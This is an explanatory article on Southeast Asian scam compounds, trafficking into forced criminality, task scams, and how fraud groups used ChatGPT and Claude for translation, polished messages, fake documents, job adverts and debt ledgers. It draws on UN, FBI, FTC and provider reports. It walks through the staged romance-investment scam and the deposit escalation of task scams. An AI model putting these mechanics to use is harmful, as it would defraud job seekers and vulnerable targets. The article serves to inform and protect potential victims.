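# Generative AI in recruitment scams and trafficking-linked fraud operations

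## How scam compounds recruit workers and defraud targets

A scam compound is a guarded site, most often in Myanmar, Cambodia or Laos, where workers commit online fraud, many of them against their will. Survivors interviewed for *A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), described sites of more than 500 acres, with armed guards, barbed wire on the walls, and supermarkets, restaurants and casinos inside. Other operators use a hotel, a gated house or a single apartment. A UN analyst said in Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026) that police raids on the big border sites have pushed more operators into villas. At sites of every size, workers write to strangers abroad, posing as a friend, a lover or an investment adviser, to persuade them to send money.

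The international police organisation INTERPOL therefore counts two distinct sets of victims, the people the scams try to defraud and the trafficked workers who write the messages, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Interpol issues fresh warning over globalisation of online scam centres*. The legal term for what happens to the workers is forced criminality, trafficking in which the traffickers make the victim commit crimes.

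Fake job offers supply this industry with both money and workers. Some take the applicant's money through a registration fee, a visa deposit or a task scam (a fake job of trivial online tasks in which the worker must pay to release supposed earnings). These applicants never leave home. Other offers bring the applicant into a compound. The two kinds may look identical from the outside, and one offer can do both. OHCHR found that one recruit's family mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a recruiter's $3,000 fee for a job that turned out to be in a scam compound.

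### From job advert to compound

Most of what is publicly known about how workers end up in scam compounds comes from survivors' testimony. OHCHR staff interviewed 19 people from ten countries between July and September 2025 and drew on statements from 45 more. The interviewees were people who got out and agreed to talk, not a random sample, and the report's percentages are better read as head counts (its "74 percent" is 14 people). The sequence of events is much the same across accounts, though.

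One of the 19, an engineer in a textile factory in Bangladesh, found a job through a Facebook group as a computer operator, offering more than five times his salary. Others answered adverts for programmers, interpreters, salespeople, restaurant staff or drivers. Recruiters usually moved the conversation from the public post to a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, then rushed the applicant. Some wanted the applicant on a plane within days.

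Applicants with no personal link to the recruiter came to trust the hiring process instead, which included several rounds of interviews, typing tests over Zoom and videos of contented employees in decent offices. One Bangladeshi man later learned that a video the compound had made of him had persuaded other Bangladeshis to come. Only about five of the 19 found the job by searching social media on their own. Seven knew and trusted the recruiter personally, and another seven first heard of the job from someone they trusted. In a separate study of 62 survivors, 79 percent had found the job through acquaintances.

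Recruitment through friends limits what a better-written advert can add, though less than it first seems, because the friend is often just forwarding an advert. One Thai woman's partner sent her a Facebook post about restaurant work, and a friend with a regular job in Cambodia told her the hiring process sounded normal.

The engineer's passport carried a restriction on emigration, but someone ushered him through his home airport anyway, and on arrival a border official guided him to the recruiter. Many recruits travel on tourist visas, sometimes with a promise that a work permit will follow. Amy Pope, who heads the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM), treats the visa as a warning sign and says in UNOG Newsroom's *Human trafficking in online scams* that applicants should ask whether the employer will get them a proper one. That is probably better advice than her other warning,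 about offers that are "too good to be true", because experts told OHCHR that the syndicates have noticed that absurd salaries scare people off and now match the pay to the job.

Once recruits arrive at the compound, operators take their passports, often claiming they need them to process visas, and in many cases their phones too. They present a contract only afterward. Another Bangladeshi survivor's contract ran for 18 months, set him a profit target of $200,000 and threatened heavy punishment if he broke the rules.

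From this point on, operators hold workers through debt bondage as well as physical confinement. The debt consists of travel costs, fines and other charges that workers cannot realistically repay. Operators bill for recruitment and living costs, deduct pay for small infractions, and add to the debt whenever a worker misses the monthly quota. Most of the survivors received some wages, but none received everything the recruiter had promised. One Thai survivor had a quota of $9,500 a day. Shifts ran past 16 hours, sometimes through the night, to match the waking hours of targets in other time zones.

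Managers enforce the quota with violence. Survivors described public torture of low-performing teams at morning assemblies, days of confinement in dark rooms, and denial of food. All had suffered or witnessed treatment that OHCHR classes as torture.

Workers leave a compound by paying, being sold to another compound, being removed in a police raid or recruiting replacements. One man paid more than $3,000 to settle his "bill", and operators asked another for $4,500. Families have received ransom demands of $30,000, and reportedly as much as $100,000, in some cases with a video call that showed the worker being tortured. After police raids, many workers go straight into immigration detention. Survivors described rewards of $300 to $2,000 for each new recruit, and operators told the engineer that he could leave if he found two people to replace him. Some recruiters are therefore captives themselves,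 which helps explain why survivors' accounts so often begin with a friend or fellow villager. After his release, the engineer tried to get the Facebook group's recruiters removed, but they continued to recruit.

### Who the workers are, and whether they chose to come

The recruits described in IOM's alert of July 28, 2026, differ from the usual picture of a trafficking victim. Recruiters look for people who speak English well and often hold degrees, Pope said, in remarks that also appear in UN News' *Forced online scams*. *Forced into Crime* (2026), from the UN's inter-agency group on trafficking (ICAT), similarly describes recruits as often educated, multilingual and digitally skilled. Some adverts have sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish and Norwegian, according to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*,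 an account of research by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

Not all workers fit this profile. Of the 19 survivors in OHCHR's sample, 11 had a graduate degree, but five had gone no further than primary or secondary school, and one expert had spoken to "many survivors who don't even know how to use a phone". Recruiters have also turned to people fleeing the war in Myanmar. IOM's account draws partly on its own casework, which covered more than 3,500 people from 39 countries between 2022 and 2025. The largest numbers came from Indonesia, India, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia, Kenya and Bangladesh. People who need a UN agency's help to get home are likely to differ from local recruits who cross one border.

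Some workers come willingly, and INTERPOL says that not everyone in a scam centre is a trafficking victim. OHCHR heard of people who knew the job was fraud and went because they needed the money. It also interviewed a man from Myanmar who was in hiding after joining the civil disobedience movement there. He took a job he had learned was scamming because he saw no other option.

Most workers who knew they would be committing fraud did not expect captivity or severe violence, and aid groups report that they met the same abuse as everyone else. Under the Palermo Protocol, the UN's 2000 trafficking treaty, a person's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant once the trafficker has used force, coercion, fraud or abuse of a vulnerable position. A worker who came knowingly but can no longer leave may therefore be a trafficking victim, while one who is paid and free to leave is simply a fraudster.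 Telling them apart takes an individual interview, which often does not happen.

### The scam from the target's side

The fraud most closely associated with the compounds is the romance-baiting scam, also known as pig butchering, which builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the target into a fake investment. It runs in three stages: first contact, trust-building and extraction. (Some sources call them hook, line and sinker, others ping, zing and sting.)

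Suppose a scammer contacts a widower in Brisbane through a dating app match or a text that seems meant for someone else. The scammer has sent the same opening to many people. Most ignore it, but the widower replies, perhaps to say that the sender has the wrong number. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* describes this mass messaging as a "scattergun" approach, in which scale matters more than precision.

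Building trust takes up most of the time. The conversation moves to a private messaging app and continues daily, covering meals, the weather, the target's late wife and the persona's difficult job. The worker typing her messages uses a script and photographs of an attractive stranger, and may share the persona with other workers. If the target asks for a video call, the group needs a way to show him the woman in the photographs. She mentions money only in passing, as something that has been going well for her.

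The theft begins when the scammer shows the target a trading site she claims to use. The scammers control the site and can make it display any balance they want. The target deposits a small sum, watches it appear to grow, and may even withdraw some of it, which is especially persuasive. He then deposits his savings. When he tries to withdraw them, the site demands a tax or a release fee. Whether or not he pays, the site and the scammer eventually disappear. By then the money has typically passed through the bank accounts of intermediaries ("mules"), into cryptocurrency, and through brokers back into ordinary banks.

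Other scams run from the same buildings are faster. A caller impersonating a police officer, for example, tries to complete all three stages in an afternoon. But workers' quotas are set in money, which comes in only at extraction, so compounds have reason to pay for anything that lets one worker keep more conversations going until then.

### The AI tools

Compounds can do all of this without artificial intelligence. Before any of the tools described below were good enough to use, they relied on scripts, stolen photographs and people who could write English.

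A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces and translates text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can draft a job advert or keep up a flirtation in a language the worker does not speak. Face-swap software replaces a person's face in a photo or live video, producing one kind of deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. An API lets another company's software send requests to an AI model and get answers back, so a small vendor can sell scammers a chat or translation program that runs on a model somebody else built. The model provider, the company that offers access to the model and sets its terms of use, can cut the vendor off if it notices this. A vendor who downloads a model and runs it privately does not depend on a provider and cannot be cut off this way.

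OHCHR reports that scam operations use AI for tasks that include writing scripts and multilingual content, choosing targets, making deepfakes and moving money. It also cites evidence that criminals use AI to search social media for people with signs of money or job trouble to target with job offers. OHCHR drew these examples from other bodies' findings and took no measurements of its own, and it acknowledges that understanding of how digital technology and trafficking intersect remains limited.

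### How much money and how many people

The most recent loss estimate, from UNODC's July 2026 threat assessment, *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, is that scams caused losses of between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand. (JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) misprints the lower figure as 8.3 billion.) Losses have at least tripled since 2023, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026). But UNODC's (2024) estimate for 2023, $18 billion to $37 billion, covered only East and South-East Asia, so part of the rise from that figure comes from adding Australia and New Zealand.

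Estimates of this kind usually start from police complaints and public surveys, then scale up to account for people who never report. The scaling is partly guesswork, so the ranges are wide. The billions in estimated losses also don't measure what the compounds earn, because they cover only one part of the world, leaving out victims in countries such as the United States and Germany, and include scams unrelated to compounds.

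Losses to fraud are easily confused with the profits from it. *Trapped Behind the Scam* (2026), an IOM press release reprinted by Island Times, presents UNODC's figure for 2023 losses as traffickers' profits. Similarly, the Stimson Center, citing the United States Institute of Peace, reports a worldwide figure of $64 billion as funds stolen, while OHCHR reports it as annual profits.

Estimates of the number of people involved are even less reliable. In 2023, OHCHR estimated that there were at least 120,000 people in Myanmar's scam hubs and another 100,000 in Cambodia's. *Tricked into a Life of Online Scamming in Southeast Asia* (Shrestha, 2025) still used those figures. By February 2026, OHCHR's estimate was at least 300,000 people from 66 countries. OHCHR called this estimate recent, but based it on a 2024 study by the Institute of Peace and some official statements that refer to "hundreds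 of thousands". UNODC now counts at least 80 countries and territories of origin.

The figure of 300,000 is an estimate of the whole workforce, both willing and unwilling. In July 2026, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported it as "up to 300,000 workers", while *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (Shelton, 2026) reported 300,000 people suffering exploitation and abuse. IOM's release says hundreds of thousands have been trafficked, UN News says hundreds of thousands are trafficked every year, and the Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) says IOM puts the number in the tens of thousands. These accounts conflict, and the safest reading is that the workforce numbers in the low hundreds of thousands and that a large but unknown share are captive.

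Researchers cannot directly count the people held in guarded compounds, so they rely on satellite images, survivors' memories of how full a site was, and the number of people who come out in raids. Official figures on those who come out are also a poor guide to how many were trafficked. Between September 2022 and December 2024, 6,364 people were removed from a single special economic zone in Laos, and the authorities formally recognised 25 of them as victims of trafficking. Either nearly everyone there was a willing criminal, which is hard to reconcile with survivors' accounts, or the authorities screened very few of them for trafficking.

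## Fake job offers that take money from applicants

Since about 2023, fake employers seeking applicants' money have increasingly used task scams. In *Paying to get paid* (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported finding no task scams in a sample of the job-scam reports it received in 2020, while they made up 39 percent of a sample from the first half of 2024.

### How a task scam takes the money

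The scam usually starts with an unexpected text or WhatsApp message offering unspecified online work. The work is liking videos or rating product pictures in an app that credits a commission for every click. Tasks often come in sets of forty, with an occasional "double task" that pays more. Many people receive small, real payouts early on. Then the app requires a deposit before they can finish the next set or withdraw their earnings. Anyone who hesitates may get an invitation to a group chat where scammers posing as experienced workers describe how well they have done.

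Here is an invented example in round numbers. Dana accepts a job rating hotel photographs.

| Day | What happens | Dana pays | Dana receives | Balance the app shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She finishes a set of tasks and withdraws her commission | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| 2 | She earns $200 and withdraws $50 of it | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| 3 | The app wants a deposit before she can finish a set | $100 | $0 | $400 |
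| 4 | It offers a rare, better-paid set, for a larger deposit | $300 | $0 | $1,500 |
| 5 | It wants a refundable fee before she can withdraw | $1,000 | $0 | $2,500 |

Dana has paid $1,400 and received $100. The $2,500 never existed. Each demand was smaller than the balance on her screen, so paying always looked cheaper than refusing. On day 5 she believed that refusing would cost her $1,500, but she had lost only $300 by then and would have lost nothing more by refusing.

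The early payouts cost the scammers little, so a task scam can make money even if most applicants drop out. At these amounts, and not counting wages, the scammers come out ahead if one in ten of the people they pay $100 later hands over the full $1,400.

### Three operations that used AI models

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, published accounts of three job-offer frauds that had used their models. The companies could read what the scammers typed into the models, which police and targets usually cannot, but they could not see the payments.

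OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that OpenAI found after a tip from Meta. The scammers used the model for little besides translating short chat messages between Urdu and English and occasionally proofreading text for websites that imitated luxury fashion, design and travel brands.

People handled the rest of the scam as "recruiters" and "mentors". Recruiters advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day plus bonuses for a few hours' effort. Mentors contacted anyone interested, usually on Telegram, and taught them to post five-star reviews on the imitation sites. Applicants practised on a training account, posting 25 to 35 reviews a day while their displayed earnings rose, and then received an "ultimate" task with a bigger bonus. Next, mentors asked for an "activation fee" and suggested borrowing it from friends or family. They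 became aggressive with applicants who refused, and made excuses and asked for more money when applicants paid.

OpenAI thinks that few of the people contacted paid. Many were openly suspicious, and some of the translated messages were from mentors asking why someone had stopped replying. It also found signs, in the chats and in online complaints, that at least some people did pay. It gives no total and says it cannot verify what happens outside its own tools. Its view of how many paid is a guess from one side of the evidence. As Dana's case suggests, a low rate would not mean that the scam failed.

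Four months later, OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) described a similar scheme. The name comes from a text message that the scammers sent to apparently random UK mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The accounts again probably operated from Cambodia, but this time the users wrote in Chinese. They used ChatGPT to translate their conversations with targets between Chinese and English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The UK is the only place where OpenAI identifies recipients.

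ChatGPT also wrote some of the cold messages, including the text that reached the investigator. The routine introductions that followed on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI notes that the introductions would have suited any conversation. The scammers did not need a model to write a greeting they could send to everyone, but they did need one when a target said things that a script did not cover.

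The evidence of losses is a little firmer here. "Employees" demanded refunds in the translated chats, and one Telegram message told a target to buy £20 of cryptocurrency and send it to an unnamed merchant. The scammers claimed to represent companies including Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, both already publicly accused of running task schemes. According to those public reports, some of the companies charged newcomers large joining fees and used part of the money to pay existing workers just enough to keep them interested. That would explain why the messages encouraged recipients to bring in others, and why OpenAI found real people on social media defending their "employers", since workers who had been paid could sincerely believe the jobs were real. OpenAI could not say how many people paid or how much.

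OpenAI places both operations in Cambodia but does not say whether the people typing worked in a compound or whether they were free to leave.

#### Why the pay was a warning sign

The Wrong Number messages offered more than $5 for a single like on TikTok. OpenAI checked online marketplaces and found sellers charging less than $10 for a thousand likes, which is under one cent each. The supposed employer was offering more than 500 times the going rate for something it could have bought in bulk that afternoon. No business has a reason to do that. (Nor does an honest one buy fake likes or ratings at all, since, as the FTC points out, doing so is illegal in the United States.)

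Task scammers probably can't lower the pay to a plausible level as easily as compound recruiters can. Their demand for a deposit works only if the balance on the screen grows larger than the deposit within days. At one cent a like, Dana would have needed 15,000 likes to see $150. So advice to compare the pay with what the work is worth should remain more useful against task scams than against the adverts that lead to captivity.

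#### Polished English in Eastern Europe

*Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), a report dated March and published in April, describes a scam in which people posed as hiring managers from real companies and approached job seekers, mainly in Eastern European countries. The scammers pasted poorly written English into Claude and asked it to rewrite the text as a native speaker would. They also used the model to improve their story about the job, write interview questions and format messages to look more official. The scammers themselves chose which companies to impersonate, found the applicants and talked to them.

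These scammers sought personal information rather than a fee. Anthropic did not confirm that they obtained any, and it does not report how many applicants they contacted or how much money was lost. The case is good evidence of what the scammers wanted from the model, but it does not show how well the model worked for them.

Generative AI weakens the common advice to look for poor writing in job adverts. Gilbert Michaud, an academic quoted alongside SmartAsset's *Where job scams happen most* (2026), still put poorly written adverts first among the warning signs. Clumsy English remains a reason for suspicion, but applicants can no longer trust an advert because it is well written. His other signs, such as requests for fees and quick offers with high salaries, do not depend on how well the scammer writes.

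In all three operations, people ran the fraud and used the models for language tasks. Scammers had translation software and bilingual colleagues long before ChatGPT, so the models should be compared with those. The clearest gain is in reach, because a worker who reads only Chinese could hold a conversation in Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole, languages for which an operator in Cambodia would struggle to hire speakers. Neither company tried to measure whether a language model does this better than an ordinary translation app, or whether smoother messages get more people to pay.

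### What people report losing

In the US, the FTC publishes figures on "job scams and employment agencies", and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) on employment fraud. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest full-year numbers.

| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI | Complaints to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $286 million | $70 million | 15,443 |
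| 2024 | $501 million | $264 million | 20,044 |
| 2025 | almost $300 million (first half only) | $363 million | 24,688 |

The half-year figure comes from Merritt (2025), *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, who also says that job scam reports to the FTC rose 19 percent compared with the first half of 2024. Losses reported to the FTC totaled $90 million in 2020. Reports nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024, to over 105,000 (FTC, 2025). Losses grew faster than reports, and much faster in the FBI's data, where the average loss per employment complaint rose from about $4,500 in 2023 to about $14,700 in 2025.

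Task scams look like a large part of the reason. The FTC estimates that about 20,000 people reported one in the first half of 2024, against about 5,000 in all of 2023. Its staff read a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year and applied the share describing a task scam to the total. That share rose from 6 percent to 39 percent, far more than the margin of error of about four percentage points on the later figure could explain. Losses reported to the FBI nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, which is consistent with this rise. People also reported losing about $41 million in cryptocurrency to job scams in the first half of 2024, roughly twice the figure for all of 2023.

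Growth may have slowed since. Click2Houston's *The job offer may be fake* (2026) cites FTC data showing more than 25,000 reports in the last quarter of 2025, with more than $150 million lost and a median loss of about $2,000. Those figures cover a wider category that includes fake business opportunities, and losses in that category averaged about $188 million a quarter in 2024. One quarter is limited evidence, though, and SmartAsset found that reports of job scams rose in every US state between 2024 and 2025. Reports of employment scams to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes consumer complaints, doubled in 2025, according to NKyTribune's *BBB study shows online employment scams are rising sharply*. Half involved text messages, and the median loss was $1,000, lower than in 2023.

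Job scams are the type of fraud that 18- to 34-year-olds most often report to the FTC, according to SmartAsset's analysis. However, older applicants lose more money per complaint. In the FBI's data for 2025, people in their fifties lost about $27,500 per employment complaint, compared with about $7,300 for people in their twenties, probably because older applicants have more savings to deposit.

The two agencies' totals can't be added together, because some people report to both and the categories differ. The FBI's employment category covers people who believe they have a legitimate job and either lose money or launder money or goods while doing it. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so a task scam that an analyst files under investment fraud isn't counted in the employment figures. Theft of personal information, the aim of the scammers Anthropic caught, may never be recorded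 as a job scam if the applicant notices it only when somebody opens an account in their name.

Most people who experience fraud don't report it. The FTC cites research by K. B. Anderson (2021) in which only 4.8 percent of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or Better Business Bureau. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey that scams of all kinds cost US adults $68 billion in 2025, while the FTC's total for reported fraud that year was about $16 billion. Both estimates could be right if people who lose large sums are more likely to complain. Neither is specific to job scams, so multiplying the job-scam totals by four or by twenty would be guesswork.

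### Counting the cases that involved AI

The FTC totals above don't separate out job scams that used AI, but the FBI does count AI-enabled scams. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says the FBI report released in April 2026 was the first to include them. The report lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses. Employment scams account for 691 of those complaints and $12.6 million of the losses, which is about 3 percent of all employment complaints and about 3 percent of all employment losses.

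The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it contains a reference to artificial intelligence, so the figure of about 3 percent doesn't establish how much job fraud involves AI. The FBI counted complaints that mention AI, but KTVU presented the result as a count of money stolen with AI's help.

Someone in the UK who paid a Wrong Number "mentor" saw ordinary English messages on Telegram, with no sign that the person at the other end was typing in Chinese. If they complained, they would have had no reason to mention AI. The same is true of the people who received messages translated from Urdu and of the job seekers in Eastern Europe. All three operations certainly used a language model, but complaints about them would most likely be classified as not involving AI.

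The count of job scams that use AI can also be too high. Some applicants report a chatbot when they were talking to a person following a script. Scams that offer fake work training an AI might also be counted, even if the scammers didn't use AI themselves.

When the FBI explains how AI figures in employment fraud, it describes fake applicants who use altered voices in online job interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the report in which Wrong Number first appeared, also describes operators who mass-produced false CVs with ChatGPT, in a pattern that matched North Korean schemes. These frauds target employers rather than job seekers, and the FBI does not say how many of the 691 complaints came from each group.

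The FBI knows that its count misses cases. People reported losing $632 million to investment scams with an AI connection, compared with more than $8 billion to investment scams overall, and the FBI says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers hadn't used AI.

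The official figures cannot show what share of job scams use AI, whether those scams take more from each applicant, or whether AI caused the rise in losses. The timing suggests a link, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and task scams took off over the following eighteen months. But scammers also turned to a more lucrative kind of fraud and to cryptocurrency over the same period, and a weak job market may have led more people to respond to them. (SmartAsset found the highest rate of reported job scams in Nevada, which also had the highest unemployment.) The FBI did not record AI mentions before 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the rise in losses. For the same reasons, the figures cannot show that AI has made little difference.

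Better evidence would have to combine model providers' records with police records. OpenAI published the names of companies that the Wrong Number scammers claimed to represent. An agency could search its complaints for those names and add up the losses, which would give a minimum for one operation known to have used AI. It would be harder to work out how much of that money the scammers got because of the model, since that would mean comparing them with similar crews that used a cheaper translation app or none.

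## The Poipet network and AI-made job adverts

OpenAI could not tell whether the people typing in the two Cambodian task scams were free to leave. In a third Cambodian case, it found users keeping accounts of what workers owed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to defraud targets, manage staff, and advertise for more. The report is probably the most detailed public evidence that a scam group has used generative AI to recruit.

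### One network, four kinds of scam

Acting on a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI found a coordinated group of accounts that were very likely run from Cambodia, and likely from the area around Poipet, a city on the Thai border with a long record of scam compounds and trafficking. It banned the accounts in the first seven months of 2026. Cambodia had launched a year-long crackdown on the compounds in July 2025 (Le, 2026, *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*), so the network was probably operating during the crackdown.

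The network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and often mixed them. Some users gained a target's affection with a dating persona, then brought up cryptocurrency or gold trading. Others posed as online gambling staff offering bonuses, or as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to generate supporting images, including passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a fake trading screen. Scammers then told targets to pay a deposit, an activation fee or the fine, and to send a screenshot of the transfer as proof.

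Judging by the scammers' own messages, OpenAI thinks the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses, and workers with quotas have reason to exaggerate.

Users also generated social media images advertising "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which presumably involved keeping up conversations with targets. The network offered flights, accommodation, meals, a visa and a work permit. The fliers were aimed at people in India, according to The Record's news report on the case, *OpenAI*. IOM advises applicants to ask about a proper work visa, but this network would have told them it provided one.

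ChatGPT probably saved the network some time, but anyone with a free design template and a colleague who writes decent English could have made a similar flier in an hour. OpenAI does not report how many adverts the users made, how widely they posted them, or whether anyone in India answered one.

### What the records establish about one worker

Some people in the network used ChatGPT for office work. They drafted internal announcements and kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They also translated discussions of immigration status, visa overstays and recruitment incentives. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention, escape attempts, and the criminal charges that people trafficked into scamming might face.

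This is a different kind of evidence from survivors' testimony. Survivors describe debt bondage afterwards, from memory, to interviewers who are often looking for it. The Poipet users wrote their records at the time, for their own use, and with no reason to make the operation look worse than it was. That the two match is good reason to think that billing workers for their own captivity is ordinary administration in this industry. (OpenAI published a summary and not the conversations themselves, so outsiders have to rely on its reading of them.)

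The records are much weaker evidence about any particular worker. Suppose one of them lists a man called Ravi as owing $2,400, including a $300 fine. That would show that someone in the network believed, or wanted others to believe, that he owed the money. But employers who don't hold workers captive also make loans and dock pay. To know whether Ravi was in debt bondage, an investigator would have to find out whether he could realistically pay off the debt and what would have happened if he had left.

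A conversation about escape is stronger evidence, but it could come from a captive looking for a way out or from a supervisor reporting that somebody had gone missing. Several workers may also share a login, so an account may not represent just one person. OpenAI says it cannot determine any particular individual's circumstances from the conversations.

The advert alone doesn't establish whether applicants were trafficked. Someone in India might take "chatter" to mean customer support, while someone who had worked in a compound would know it meant scam work. The international definition of trafficking requires an act such as recruiting or harbouring someone, a means such as force or deception, and the purpose of exploitation. The advert is evidence of the act. Whether there was deception depends on what the applicant understood the job to be, and whether there was force depends on what happened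 after they arrived.

Combined with other evidence, such records could still be very important to a worker facing prosecution. In June 2026, UN member states agreed for the first time that people who commit offences as a direct consequence of being trafficked are victims and that states must treat them as such, according to ICAT (2026). A worker who claims that protection usually has little evidence beyond their own account. An employer's ledger listing the worker's name and supposed debt would support the claim. OpenAI passed what it calls relevant indicators to the authorities but did not say whether they included workers' records.

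### Adverts without mistakes

The usual claim is that AI has removed the errors that used to give fake job adverts away. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst in INTERPOL's human trafficking unit, made this claim in a February 2026 interview for Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*. She said analysts used to see mistakes in the adverts that raised doubts, but now anyone can generate a realistic one within seconds.

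This is surely right about what the tools can do, and the Poipet fliers are an example of a network using them this way. But Baroud gave no figures for how many adverts recruiters now make with AI or how many people respond to them.

INTERPOL's *Human Trafficking-Fueled Scam Centres* (June 2025) stated, under future directions, that criminals had "reportedly" used AI to generate convincing job adverts. INTERPOL's press release for the report made the same claim without "reportedly".

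Fake adverts and interviews can also look professional without AI. UNODC's Sylwia Gawronska says that criminals now design the adverts to be convincing and spread them through legitimate job platforms, messaging apps and social media groups. Her colleague Rebecca Miller, quoted in TimesLIVE's *UNODC urges strengthened prevention to combat human trafficking* (2025), said that some victims had gone through as many as four online interviews that seemed legitimate.

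UNODC and the European Union connect AI with scam centres in a joint statement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *UNODC and the EU warn of rising human trafficking for criminal activities* (2026), but they make only the broad claim that criminal groups use AI to expand their operations. IOM issued its alert on recruitment the same week, and UN News' account of it describes adverts for ordinary-looking jobs without mentioning AI.

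Many recruiters post implausible adverts. The Korea Times' *‘Earn $8,900 a month’* (2025) found social media full of adverts offering that salary, free airfare and luxury housing, two months after a Korean student's death in Cambodia made the danger national news. In late October 2026, Le found a Telegram advert for a modelling job in Pakistan that paid $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a shift from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. A language model could correct the advert's grammar, but the hours and pay would still be strange.

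The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, examined the terms of job adverts rather than their spelling in *Trafficking into Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). Its researchers coded 82 adverts from Facebook, Telegram, LinkedIn and the Russian network VK against 33 indicators, including offers of relocation and housing, help with visas, the handling of documents, and work in cryptocurrency or online gambling. They also reviewed about 750 Telegram recruitment messages. They graded each advert by how many indicators occurred together, from likely legitimate to probable trafficking for scams.

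The Poipet flier would show at least three of these signs, however well AI had polished it, but an advert from an honest hotel chain hiring abroad might show the same three. The OSCE warns that its method can flag a high-risk advert but cannot confirm trafficking in any one case, and it did not check its grades against police files. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst, had the same problem when he helped a labour rights group build a tool for checking adverts. In CENTRAL's *Job Scam Detector Tool Launched to Verify Employment Fraud*, he says that real and fake posts are hard to tell apart without clear evidence, partly because genuine recruiters in Cambodia also hire through TikTok and Facebook.

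### Where the forecasts come from

Many statements about AI and trafficking lead back to *New Frontiers* (2024), a short policy brief that the OSCE wrote with the support office of the Bali Process, a forum of mostly Asia-Pacific governments that works against people smuggling and trafficking. The brief acknowledges that there had been "very little research" into how traffickers use generative AI.

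According to the brief, traffickers were already pasting machine translations into their conversations, which affected recruitment into scam centres in two ways. Recruiters could approach speakers of less common languages, who had been partly protected by a shortage of recruiters fluent in those languages. They could also take on people with weaker language skills, since software could do the translating. The brief describes both developments as in their infancy, and reports that only some scammers in the centres used AI, and only in some contexts.

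The rest of the brief describes hypothetical scenarios, including software agents that search social networks for likely recruits and chat with them for months, crowds of fake employees who vouch for a fake employer, and cloned voices of people the applicant trusts. The brief also charts how the cost and skill needed for each might fall over time, but these charts are illustrative, labelled as not to scale, and contain no measurements.

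Later writers were less careful. The brief predicts that deceptive online recruitment is likely to be traffickers' most common use of generative AI. OHCHR repeated this in nearly the same words in February 2026, as something experts had noted. *Synthetic Proximity*, Levesque's University of Hull paper, cites the brief and treats AI-generated adverts for scam centres as already evident. The Bali Process office went further than its own brief when it announced a follow-up, *RSO-OSCE webinar series on artificial intelligence and trafficking in persons*, writing that traffickers can now use free or cheap AI tools to run operations that target people on several continents at once. Someone who read all four might mistake them for independent findings.

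The forecasts may still turn out to be right. The brief's claims about language can now be compared, at least roughly, with what has happened in the two years since.

Workers now come from more places, as would be expected if AI helped recruiters cross language barriers. INTERPOL says that the early victims were mostly Chinese speakers from Asia, and that in the three years to mid-2025 traffickers also brought people from South America, Western Europe and East Africa. However, many of the new recruits come from countries such as Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, where recruiters can advertise in English. Growth in recruitment is weak evidence that AI translation helped unless it includes people whom recruiters previously could not write to.

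The claim that workers' own language skills would matter less looks weaker, because compounds apparently still value workers who can write to targets unaided. Survivors told the OSCE that compounds sell workers to one another for between $5,000 and $30,000, depending on the languages they speak. Recruiters were still seeking good English speakers in July 2026, according to IOM. The turn towards recruits with little schooling fits the brief's claim, but recruiting people fleeing Myanmar's war would produce the same change.

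### Recruitment by people

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, was his family's breadwinner and could not find work. A local recruitment agency offered him a customer service job in Bangkok. He told Reuters that the flight was his first trip overseas, and that men abducted him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar (*ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

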